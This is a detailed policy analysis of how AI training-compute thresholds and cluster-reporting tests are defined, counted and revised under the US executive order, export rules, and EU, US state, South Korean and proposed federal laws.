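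The change in the last row could have exempted existing clusters. A company that already owned 120,000 H100s "possessed" a cluster, but it might not have been acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. The bureau probably did not intend this exemption, because its explanation of the rule refers to organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" clusters. A company that expanded from 90,000 chips to 110,000 would have had a weaker claim to the exemption, since on any reading it would have been developing a cluster above the threshold.

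The bureau's list of topics for follow-up questions also omitted a cluster's location and total computing power, the two facts that the order specifically required. The bureau could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive.

The law firm Steptoe (2024) pointed out another possible gap. The proposal covered the foreign branches of US companies but did not mention their subsidiaries, which suggested that the rule excluded them. If so, a US company could have avoided reporting a cluster abroad by having a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary acquire it.

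### Runs spread over several sites

Suppose a developer has 40,000 H100s at each of three sites and trains one model on all of them. The three sites together have a capacity of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If utilisation stays at 40% despite the distance between sites, they reach 10^26 operations in about 24 days. But each site has a capacity of only 4.0 × 10^19 operations per second, or 7.9 × 10^19 in 8-bit arithmetic, so no site meets the order's test at either precision.

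The result under the Commerce proposal depends on the network:

| Arrangement of the 120,000 chips | Order | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One site, with 200 Gbit/s networking | Covered | Not covered |
| One site, with 400 Gbit/s networking | Covered | Covered |
| Three sites, with 400 Gbit/s networking within and between them | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Three sites, with 400 Gbit/s within them and 200 Gbit/s between them | Not covered | Not covered |

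The third arrangement is probably covered, but this is uncertain because the proposed regulation required "data center networking", which usually means the network inside a data centre. An owner could argue that a cable between two cities does not qualify. But the bureau's explanation of the rule refers only to "networking", and the bureau had removed the requirement of a single data centre, both of which favour counting the sites together.

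Neither text explains how to measure the speed of a connection. If ten 100 Gbit/s cables join two halls, the halls can exchange 1,000 Gbit/s, but no single cable exceeds 100 Gbit/s. An owner who measured each cable separately could treat the halls as two clusters under either text. An official would have good reason to add the cables together, because the developer can use all of them at once in the same training run.

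Sites connected by a slow link may still be able to train a model together, because sites that exchange updates less often need less network capacity. A developer who found a way to train well with infrequent exchanges could avoid both cluster tests with little drawback.

It is also unclear where a single data centre ends, because the order did not define the term. For example, a company might build four halls on one campus, each with its own power supply. In a different part of its rules, on approving foreign data-centre operators, the bureau described a data centre as "a facility or 'facilities'" housing a networked computer system, according to AGORA's copy of the diffusion rule. Under that description, the campus would count as one data centre.

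Spreading a training run over several sites did not exempt a model from the order's general reporting duties, because the separate test for models had no condition about location. The gap mattered more for foreign customers of US cloud providers. In section 4.2(c), Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, a model qualified only if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer could have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without meeting this definition, either by using three smaller sites or by running a single cluster of 40,000 H100s for longer.

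### Total processing performance

The number of chips a cluster needs to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so a drafter could either specify a precision or adjust for it. The export rules adjust for it with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 in both 16-bit arithmetic (989 × 16) and 8-bit arithmetic (1,978 × 8).

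This makes TPP a good measure of how much hardware a buyer has, but a less direct guide to how soon the buyer could train a model using 10^26 operations. The laws that regulate models count every operation equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic reaches the threshold in half the time, but its TPP stays the same.

In the diffusion rule, the bureau used TPP to limit the quantity of chips that companies could export. An exporter calculated a shipment's total by adding up the scores of its chips. The bureau's reason for controlling chips was that developers need large clusters of them to train the most advanced models (Bureau of Industry and Security). The main limits, converted into H100s, were:

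| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips one buyer could receive each year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Normal allocation for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Largest allocation for a country that gave the US government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved operator in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
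| Approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP. Even the largest country allocation was slightly too small for one cluster of that size. However, approved operators had separate allowances that did not count against the country's allocation, and by 2027 one of them could have installed enough chips in a single country for three such clusters.

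The limits applied to totals, so a buyer could not avoid them by splitting its orders. The annual limit of 26.9 million TPP covered combined shipments from all exporters to the same ultimate parent company. When exporters notified the bureau of certain other shipments, they had to give the total TPP of the cluster "once the cluster is complete". For approved operators, the bureau counted installed chips, so an operator could replace broken chips without using up its allowance.

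The limits for a company approved to build data centres in many countries were percentages rather than fixed amounts. A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries and territories could place at most 25% of its total TPP outside those places, and at most 7% in any one country outside them. With a total of 10 billion TPP, it could have placed about 44,000 H100s in one such country.

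None of these limits depended on how the owner arranged the chips, so spreading 20,000 H100s over several sites would not have reduced the amount counted. But the total included only chips powerful enough to fall under the strictest chip controls. A buyer could have built a large cluster from weaker chips without using any of its allocation.

### Cluster thresholds in December 2026

Nobody has to report a cluster under the order's test or the Commerce version today, and the main laws on AI models in the US states, the EU and South Korea count total operations instead. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, also defined frontier models by total operations and frontier developers by revenue, and its definitions included no test of cluster capacity.

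In August 2026, the export rules still had a capacity threshold in the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of a supercomputer, which the bureau uses to control exports for certain supercomputer projects. A system qualifies if its theoretical capacity is at least 100 petaflops (1 petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. That is enough space for 400 racks of the size the bureau gives as an example.

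This definition specifies the precision of the operations, which the order leaves unclear. Its two figures are equal when weighted by bit length (100 × 64 = 200 × 32). Weighted the same way, a cluster that performs 10^20 16-bit operations per second has 250 times that capacity. But because the figures cover only 64-bit and 32-bit operations, a cluster of chips designed almost entirely for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic could train a very large model and still fall below both.

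Federal officials have also measured AI facilities by their electricity use. The White House's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. If 101,000 H100s shared 100 megawatts, each would have about 990 watts, including its share of the power for cooling and networking. Electricity use is simple to check with a utility company and does not depend on numerical precision. But it is a poor substitute for a count of operations, because newer chips generally perform more operations with the same power.

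## Applying several laws to the same model

The provider in the earlier ledger performed 1.24 × 10^26 operations and, on the most likely reading of the EU guidelines, counts 1.05 × 10^26 of them. That count is more than ten times the EU threshold but only 5% above the 10^26 threshold that the US states and South Korea use. Its legal status under the state and South Korean laws therefore depends on whether it counts items that make no difference to its EU duties.

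### The ledger outside the EU

California's definition, in the copy on Counsel Stack, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In units of 10^25 operations, pre-training (8.0) and the reinforcement-learning updates (0.4) clearly count, for a total of 8.4. Including the attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning (1.2) raises the total to 9.6. Also including the private synthetic data (0.9) raises it to 10.5, the only total that passes the threshold.

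There is a strong argument for counting the attempts and a weaker one for counting the synthetic data, so the best reading of SB 53 puts the model 4% below the threshold. The provider should not rely on that reading, because an official who treated the abandoned pre-training attempt (1.0) as part of "the original training run" would get 10.6 even without the synthetic data. Underestimating the compute by 5% would also put the model over the threshold.

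The New York and Illinois laws probably give the same three totals. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 largely matched all three states' definitions of a frontier model, which suggests that those definitions are similar. The provider should still check whether each law mentions reinforcement learning. If one mentions only fine-tuning, the provider could argue that reinforcement learning is not fine-tuning and count 8.0.

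South Korea's draft notice covers all computation related to training, including the synthetic data and probably reward model training (0.1), for a total of 10.6. The provider could leave out the abandoned attempt because it did not improve the model. It might also try to leave out the synthetic samples it rejected. If it rejected nine in ten, the total would fall by 0.81 to 9.8. An official could answer, as the European Commission does, that the provider had to generate all the samples to find the good ones.

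| Law and reading | Items counted | Total (10^25) | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, narrowest | Pre-training and reinforcement-learning updates | 8.4 | No |
| SB 53, most likely | The same, plus reinforcement-learning attempts | 9.6 | No |
| SB 53, with synthetic data | The same, plus private synthetic data | 10.5 | Yes |
| South Korea, most likely | The same, plus training of the reward model | 10.6 | Yes |
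| South Korea, without rejected samples | The same, less nine tenths of the synthetic data | 9.8 | No |

Even at 10.6, the system would have to meet South Korea's two other conditions before its developer had any safety duties.

### The rules side by side

In the table below, "stated" means that a law or its official guidance contains the rule, and "silent" means that neither has a rule on the point. "Inferred" marks a conclusion from related evidence, which for New York and Illinois is mostly the similarity of their laws to California's. The South Korean entries come from drafts, guidelines and law firms' summaries, so they are less certain than the EU and California ones.

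| | EU, 10^25 threshold | California | New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Stated: floating-point, at any precision | Stated: integer or floating-point | Inferred: as California | Stated: floating-point |
| Stages | Stated: all that contribute to capabilities | Stated: original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | New York's fine-tuning stated; the rest inferred | Stated: all computation related to training |
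| Exclusions | Stated: six examples | Silent | Inferred: none listed | Stated: computation that made no material contribution |
| Unit | Stated: a model, throughout its life | Stated: a model | Stated: a model | Stated: a system |
| Method | Stated: any, with two described | Silent | Inferred: none set | Stated: three methods |
| Error | Stated: 30% | Silent | Inferred: no margin | Inferred: no margin |
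| Timing | Stated: notify within two weeks of foreseeing the total | Stated: status begins when training begins | Inferred: as California | Stated: documents due three months after the company's own finding |

### Which differences matter

Most of these differences affect only developers close to a threshold. For a developer that divides its compute in the same proportions as the ledger, the three readings of SB 53 lead to different results only if it performs between about 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total. Under the EU guidelines, the corresponding range is about 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25. A model in the EU range is far too small for the US state laws, and one in the California range is far above the EU threshold, so a developer with this mix is never in doubt about both laws at once.

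For example, if a tenth of the provider's operations were integer operations and it counted only floating-point ones, its South Korean total would fall from 10.6 to 9.5, below the threshold. Its EU total would also fall by a tenth but would still be more than nine times the EU threshold. The EU's 30% margin hardly matters to this provider either, since a total 30% lower would still be seven times the threshold. In California, an error of a few per cent could change whether the total is above the threshold.

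Timing matters even for a developer far above every threshold. The developer's status under California law begins on the first day of training, and the EU deadline can pass before then.

The duties for covered models also differ more than the compute counts do. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum. A repeated violation can cost up to $3 million in New York and Illinois, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A developer that treats a borderline model as covered in all three states should therefore plan for the 72-hour limit.

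### One record for every law

A developer that keeps only its EU total of 10.5 cannot work out the 9.6 that California might require. It should instead record each computing job separately and apply each law's rules afterwards. For each job, the record should include:

- its purpose and dates, and the company that ran it;
- the operations performed, with integer and floating-point operations separate and any recomputation shown on its own line;
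- whether the final model used the job's weights or any text it generated;
- how much of that text the developer kept, and whether and when it published it;
- any open or purchased models and data that the job relied on;
- the estimation method and the likely error.

Casper and colleagues recommend a similar itemised report that would also give the cost of each activity and explain whether the developer did it only to reduce risks. The cost figures would become useful if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its spending test.

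With such a record, the developer can calculate every law's total from the same entries, and can recalculate when a law changes without investigating again. It should keep the entries it excludes, because another law may count them. It should also give every authority the same facts. Because the legal tests differ, a developer may tell the Commission that the compute used to generate its synthetic data counts and tell California that it does not, but it could not credibly give them different accounts of whether the data improved the model.

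### Seven principles for a common count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting compute and cost, which they did not write for any particular law. No current law follows all seven.

Casper and colleagues' broadest principle is to count all the computation used in developing the system. This includes teacher models, discarded branches, recomputed results and even the multiplications by zero that chips perform when developers use dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Under this principle, the ledger's total would be between 11.6 and 12.4, depending on whether ablations and evaluations count. South Korea's draft comes closest to this approach, although it lets developers leave out work that did not help. Casper and colleagues cite the Commission's 2025 draft in support of counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude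 the training of parent models.

The main reason given for such a broad count is distillation. DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from R1, a stronger model, yet the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. The principle would count the compute used to train R1, but it would also give a higher total to a developer that ran more experiments or restarted a faulty run.

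The principle of excluding open resources conflicts with the Commission's rule on inherited weights but matches its treatment of publicly accessible synthetic data. SB 53 can be read either way on inherited weights. The principle also does not settle how to treat a developer who builds on an open model that has already passed a threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want a separate limit for additional training, as SB 1047 had.

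Casper and colleagues would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests or testing for threats to national security. The EU excludes the testing but counts the refusal training. SB 53 counts fine-tuning regardless of its purpose. The exemption would reward safety work, but it would also give developers a reason to label ordinary training as safety training. Casper and colleagues would therefore require a justification that auditors can check.

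Allowing reasonable estimates is the principle closest to existing practice, at least in the EU. Casper and colleagues would let developers who buy text from a closed model estimate the compute from the market price. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, $2 million of text represents about 2 × 10^24 operations. The true figure is probably lower, because the price includes the seller's profit.

Of the laws compared here, the EU's rules come closest to requiring itemised reports, since providers must describe how they estimated the compute when they notify the Commission. But the guidelines do not require a separate figure for every activity.

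Another principle, proposed by Casper and colleagues, is that a model should be covered if it passes either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required an ordinary new model to pass both. Casper and colleagues prefer separate tests because developers can trade cost for compute. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $150 million would be covered under their rule but not under SB 1047. Their rule would also remove the exemption that the earlier cost tests gave to cheap training runs.

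The last principle is to update thresholds and counting standards regularly, for example every three or six months. None of the laws compared here requires reviews that often.

### Calls for a standard

In 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only two public sets of guidelines for this kind of accounting: the Frontier Model Forum's brief and the Commission's draft. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute across different model designs and training techniques, and warned that the lack of one could make reporting difficult.

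To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues proposed letting developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of training compute. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the typical error left after averaging the hardware and formula estimates. Officials could still ask developers to count any item.

This shortcut works well only for a model far from a threshold. Under their framework, which excludes reusable synthetic data, the ledger's total is 9.6 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning accounts for 1.6 × 10^25 of that, or about 17%, so the provider could leave it out and report 8.0 × 10^25. For a model with a total 10% higher, the same omission would lower the reported figure from 10.6 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

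CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants the standards bodies NIST (the US government's standards institute), ISO and IEEE to work with large AI companies on a common standard for compute accounting. It compares compute with money, which companies record under common accounting principles so that investors and auditors can compare them. Many large AI companies already track compute internally, but their methods differ, sometimes even between divisions of the same company. Existing software often estimates compute instead of measuring it, or works only with one supplier's products.

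The comparison with financial accounting works better for records than for legal totals. CSET wants the same standard to help measure environmental impact, which includes the electricity used by failed runs and evaluations. For that purpose, the ledger's total would be at least 12.4. A regulator using compute as a rough measure of capability has good reason to leave out failed runs and evaluations. A standard could therefore define the entries in the record and how to measure each one, and let each legislature choose which entries to add up.

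California can already take such a standard into account. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model, it must consider "widely accepted national and international standards", according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

### States, Congress and other countries

State legislators are making their definitions more alike by copying other states' laws, but they do not always copy the current text. Arizona's HB 4098 used the same operation, cost and distillation tests as the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. New York has since repealed the cost and distillation tests. If Arizona enacted the bill with those tests, a small distilled model could be a frontier model there and nowhere else in the country.

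More states are likely to try to pass AI laws. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

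A federal override would not by itself settle how to count compute. The U.S. House draft of the FRONTIER Act lists nearly the same stages as California's law, so the ledger totals are again 8.4, 9.6 and 10.5. The draft lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold and define substantial modifications, but its list of rulemaking powers does not include deciding how to count operations. Congress could add that power. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes an arrangement in which Congress sets a threshold in a statute and an agency issues and updates the technical definition.

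The draft would not repeal the state definitions either, although it targets the main duties they trigger. The override in the July text has no end date. The three-year override that Fiefia criticised at a panel in December comes from the June discussion draft.

Representative Trahan's revised outline would leave more protective state laws in force, which could make the federal count a minimum. If Congress left out synthetic data and a state counted it, the ledger's model would be a frontier model only in that state. Broadband Breakfast raises the unresolved question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state law with a broader definition but lighter duties would be especially hard to classify.

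It is uncertain whether Congress will override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Representative Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That schedule looked unlikely at the end of November because the revised text was still unpublished. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which favours Trahan's version over the July text.

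Even people who want federal rules disagree about whether those rules should override state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its override of state law makes it "net-negative as written". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard and warns that states could define AI products differently. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it can't be used to work out the cost of different compute counts.

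There appears to be no treaty on counting training compute and no agreement by which one country accepts another's figure. Accepting another country's measurements would be easier than accepting its totals, since the EU and South Korea leave different items out of their totals. Erben and colleagues note that most ways of checking developers' figures, such as obtaining usage data from cloud providers, would need international coordination because developers and their chips are spread around the world.

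### The case against standardising early

A common standard could become outdated quickly. Erben and colleagues say that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They also warn that every fixed definition encourages developers to design training methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. If every law adopted the same definition, one such method would work everywhere. At present, a provider can remove its synthetic data from the EU count by publishing it, but publishing has no clear advantage in South Korea, where the draft exclusion does not depend on publication.

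Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubt that the number of operations will remain a useful measure. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that thresholds lead developers to avoid designs that need a lot of compute, or to stop training early and release a less reliable model. A worldwide standard would give developers more reason to do both.

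Delay also causes problems, because developers and officials must interpret incomplete laws by themselves in the meantime. Changing a definition is disruptive too. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that plans a release around a technique whose compute does not count, but the definition changes before the release. Such a change affects more companies when more of them rely on the same standard.

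These objections apply mainly to the choice of which items to count. A standards body could decide now whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, since the answer does not depend on the latest training technique. It could also decide how to record recomputation and number formats. The treatment of synthetic data and parent models is less suited to standardizing now, because developers are still changing how they use both.

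## How the counting rules are revised

No compute threshold now in force adjusts automatically, and neither do the rules on what to count, so somebody has to decide when they are out of date. In most places, one group of people can change the threshold and another can change the counting method, at very different speeds.

### Why the rules go out of date

Each year, chips become cheaper and more plentiful, so more companies can afford a training run of a given size. According to an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs were growing faster, at four- to fivefold a year, according to Erben and colleagues in 2025.

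When EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. If the threshold had since grown as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, it would be between about 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026.

Whether a legislator should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. But better algorithms let developers produce the same abilities with less compute, so a legislator who wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

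Changing the threshold does not help when developers make models more capable in ways that the count misses. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and none of the laws compared here counts that computation, because it happens when somebody uses the model. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later let it use a hundred times as much computation on each question. The answers might improve greatly without any change in the training compute.

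Post-training that uses little compute causes a similar problem. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers kept improving the same old base models this way. Lowering the thresholds would cover many more models without identifying the most capable. They saw no sign of this happening in 2025, although they thought the link between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened.

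### How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had estimated that 33 publicly disclosed models used at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

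These counts are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and for eight models it gives no figure, only reasons to think they passed 10^25 FLOP. It inferred the compute of several others from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 10^24.

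For later dates there are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10^26, meaning models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or otherwise important:

| Scenario | Above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
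| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The uncertainty is even greater at 10^25. Erben and colleagues forecast the cumulative number of models above that level at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models.

The number of models with legal duties could differ from all these figures. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. Its estimates also don't follow the EU's list of which compute to include. For example, counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data could put a model over 10^25 FLOP when Epoch AI places it just below.

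Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators have little of the expertise that each assessment requires. The EU threshold already covers more models than that. The median forecast is that the US threshold of 10^26 will also cover more than 20 at about the time the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

### Who can change the rules

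#### The EU

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary", so that it reflects the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding measure that lets the Commission change or supplement details of a law without new legislation. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to act, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy.

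The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but the Act supports raising it more than lowering it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If every developer's algorithms improve tenfold, the most advanced models will probably still be those trained with the most compute, so the Commission would not need to lower the threshold to identify them.

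The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each block a delegated act. They have three months to object after the Commission notifies them, and either can extend this by another three. If the Commission notified them of a new threshold on 15 January 2027, the threshold could normally enter into force in mid-April, or in mid-July after an extension. It could do so sooner if both said they would not object. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts, though acts already in force would remain valid.

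Article 51(3) covers the threshold but not the method of counting toward it. The European Commission relies mainly on its guidelines for the method, and it can amend or withdraw them without asking Parliament or the Council. It has set no date for a review but has promised one as soon as experience with the rules, court decisions or changes in technology and the market make it necessary.

Changing the counting method can have the same effect as changing the threshold. If the Commission added reinforcement-learning samples to the exclusions in its guidelines, the provider in the earlier example, with a likely total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer have to notify. Raising the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have the same result for that provider, but Parliament and the Council could block that change. The guidelines are not binding, however, and a court could reject an exclusion that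 conflicted with the Act.

The Act gives the Commission one way to set binding rules for counting compute. Article 53(5) lets it adopt delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate certain figures in their technical documentation, including training compute. Such an act would not formally govern the 10^25 test, but a provider would find it hard to use different methods for its documentation and its notification without explaining why.

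#### California and New York

California's legislature kept control of both the compute threshold and the counting method. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence each year and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

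The department can only recommend changes, but these can cover the counting method as well as the compute threshold, because the definition of a frontier model includes the list of training stages. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027 to carry out the first recommendations, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed faster changes, because a state agency could have changed that bill's operation thresholds by regulation from 2027.

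New York's amended RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An agency can generally use such power to settle questions that a statute leaves open, such as whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the total. It usually cannot change a number that the legislature enacted, so the office would need express permission in the Act to move the 10^26 threshold by rule. The office is therefore better placed to settle how compute is counted than to change the threshold. The Commission is in a similar position with its guidelines, but unlike those guidelines, the office's rules would bind developers.

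#### South Korea and the US federal government

South Korea's government can change both the compute threshold and the counting rules without new legislation from the National Assembly. The threshold is in a presidential decree, which the cabinet can amend, and the counting rules are in a draft notice that the science ministry controls.

Biden's 2023 order gave the Commerce Department similar freedom. It told the Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and it allowed the updates to tighten or loosen those conditions. The department used this power in its September 2024 proposal, which left the model threshold unchanged but specified how to count a multiply-accumulate. Because the power came from an executive order, the next president was able to end it with another executive order.

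| Rule | Who decides | Can they change the threshold? | Can they change the counting method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes, 10^25 in either direction | Only for technical documentation |
| EU guidelines | Commission | Only 10^23 and the one-third rule | Yes, but not bindingly |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice | Yes | Yes |
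| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not | Probably, where the Act is silent |
| South Korea | Cabinet for the decree, ministry for the notice | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | Commerce Department | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, but only upward | Only what counts as a substantial modification |

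### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

The July draft of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute threshold by regulation. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation is published. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing by a factor of four to five each year, it would grow by a factor of 16 to 25 in the two years that could pass between reviews.

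The draft also directs the Under Secretary to set the number so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. This instruction can conflict with the limit on the Under Secretary's power.

Suppose that training a model able to help someone make a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 operations when the bill becomes law, and that better algorithms later reduce this to 2 × 10^25. A developer who trains such a model with the smaller number of operations creates the same danger but is not a frontier developer, because the threshold is 10^26. To follow the instruction, the Under Secretary would have to set the threshold below 2 × 10^25, but the Under Secretary cannot lower it from 10^26.

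| Law | Does the cheaper model exceed the threshold? | Who could change that? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July draft | No | Congress |
| California SB 53 | No | The state legislature |
| South Korea's decree | No | The cabinet |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No change needed |

The EU result would change if the ability had originally taken 5 × 10^25 operations. The more efficient model would then need only 5 × 10^24 and would fall below the EU threshold too. The Commission could then lower the threshold, or keep it and designate the model individually.

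There is a serious argument for letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, as the draft does. Lowering a threshold brings in old models as well as new ones. A cut to 10^25 would cover GPT-4, from 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, which are no longer considered frontier models. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering a threshold as a last resort and prefer other regulatory tools for abilities that have spread to smaller models. With an upward-only power, small developers also know that an official cannot bring them under the law by changing the number.

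Erben and colleagues also mention a simpler solution to the problem of old models, which is to apply the lower threshold only to models developed after a certain date. That would complicate the law slightly, but it would let the Under Secretary follow the draft's instruction. Without such a cutoff, the bill's test is based on danger, but the power it grants is suited to tracking the largest training runs.

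It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. Suppose a regulation raised the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations then proved dangerous. Agencies can usually repeal their own regulations, and repealing this one would restore the 10^26 in the statute. But a developer could object that the repeal lowers the threshold, which the draft does not allow. An Under Secretary who doubted that an increase could be reversed would have good reason to raise the threshold slowly.

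### Revisions up to December 2026

The main thresholds have not changed. US state laws use the 10^26 figure that Biden chose in October 2023, and the EU still uses the 10^25 figure from the original AI Act.

In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

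EU legislators then left the 10^25 threshold unchanged when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Article 51, which contains the threshold, stays the same. The regulation restates the rules on delegated acts and keeps the Commission's power to change the threshold. That power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold by December.

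Most revisions came before the rule took effect, as with the EU's lower threshold and New York's cost and distillation tests. South Korea's ministry was still consulting on its counting rules in August. Regulators have not yet shown that they can change a compute threshold once companies are complying with it.

### Fixed and adjustable thresholds

With a fixed threshold, a developer knows its duties before it commits money. Training runs typically take two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues. If a government lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 halfway through a run of 8 × 10^25, the developer would acquire duties it had not planned for. The threshold also largely determines which companies the law regulates, which is a democratic argument for leaving it to legislators.

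Leaving a threshold fixed also has a drawback, because officials have to spread their attention over more and more models that are no longer advanced. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

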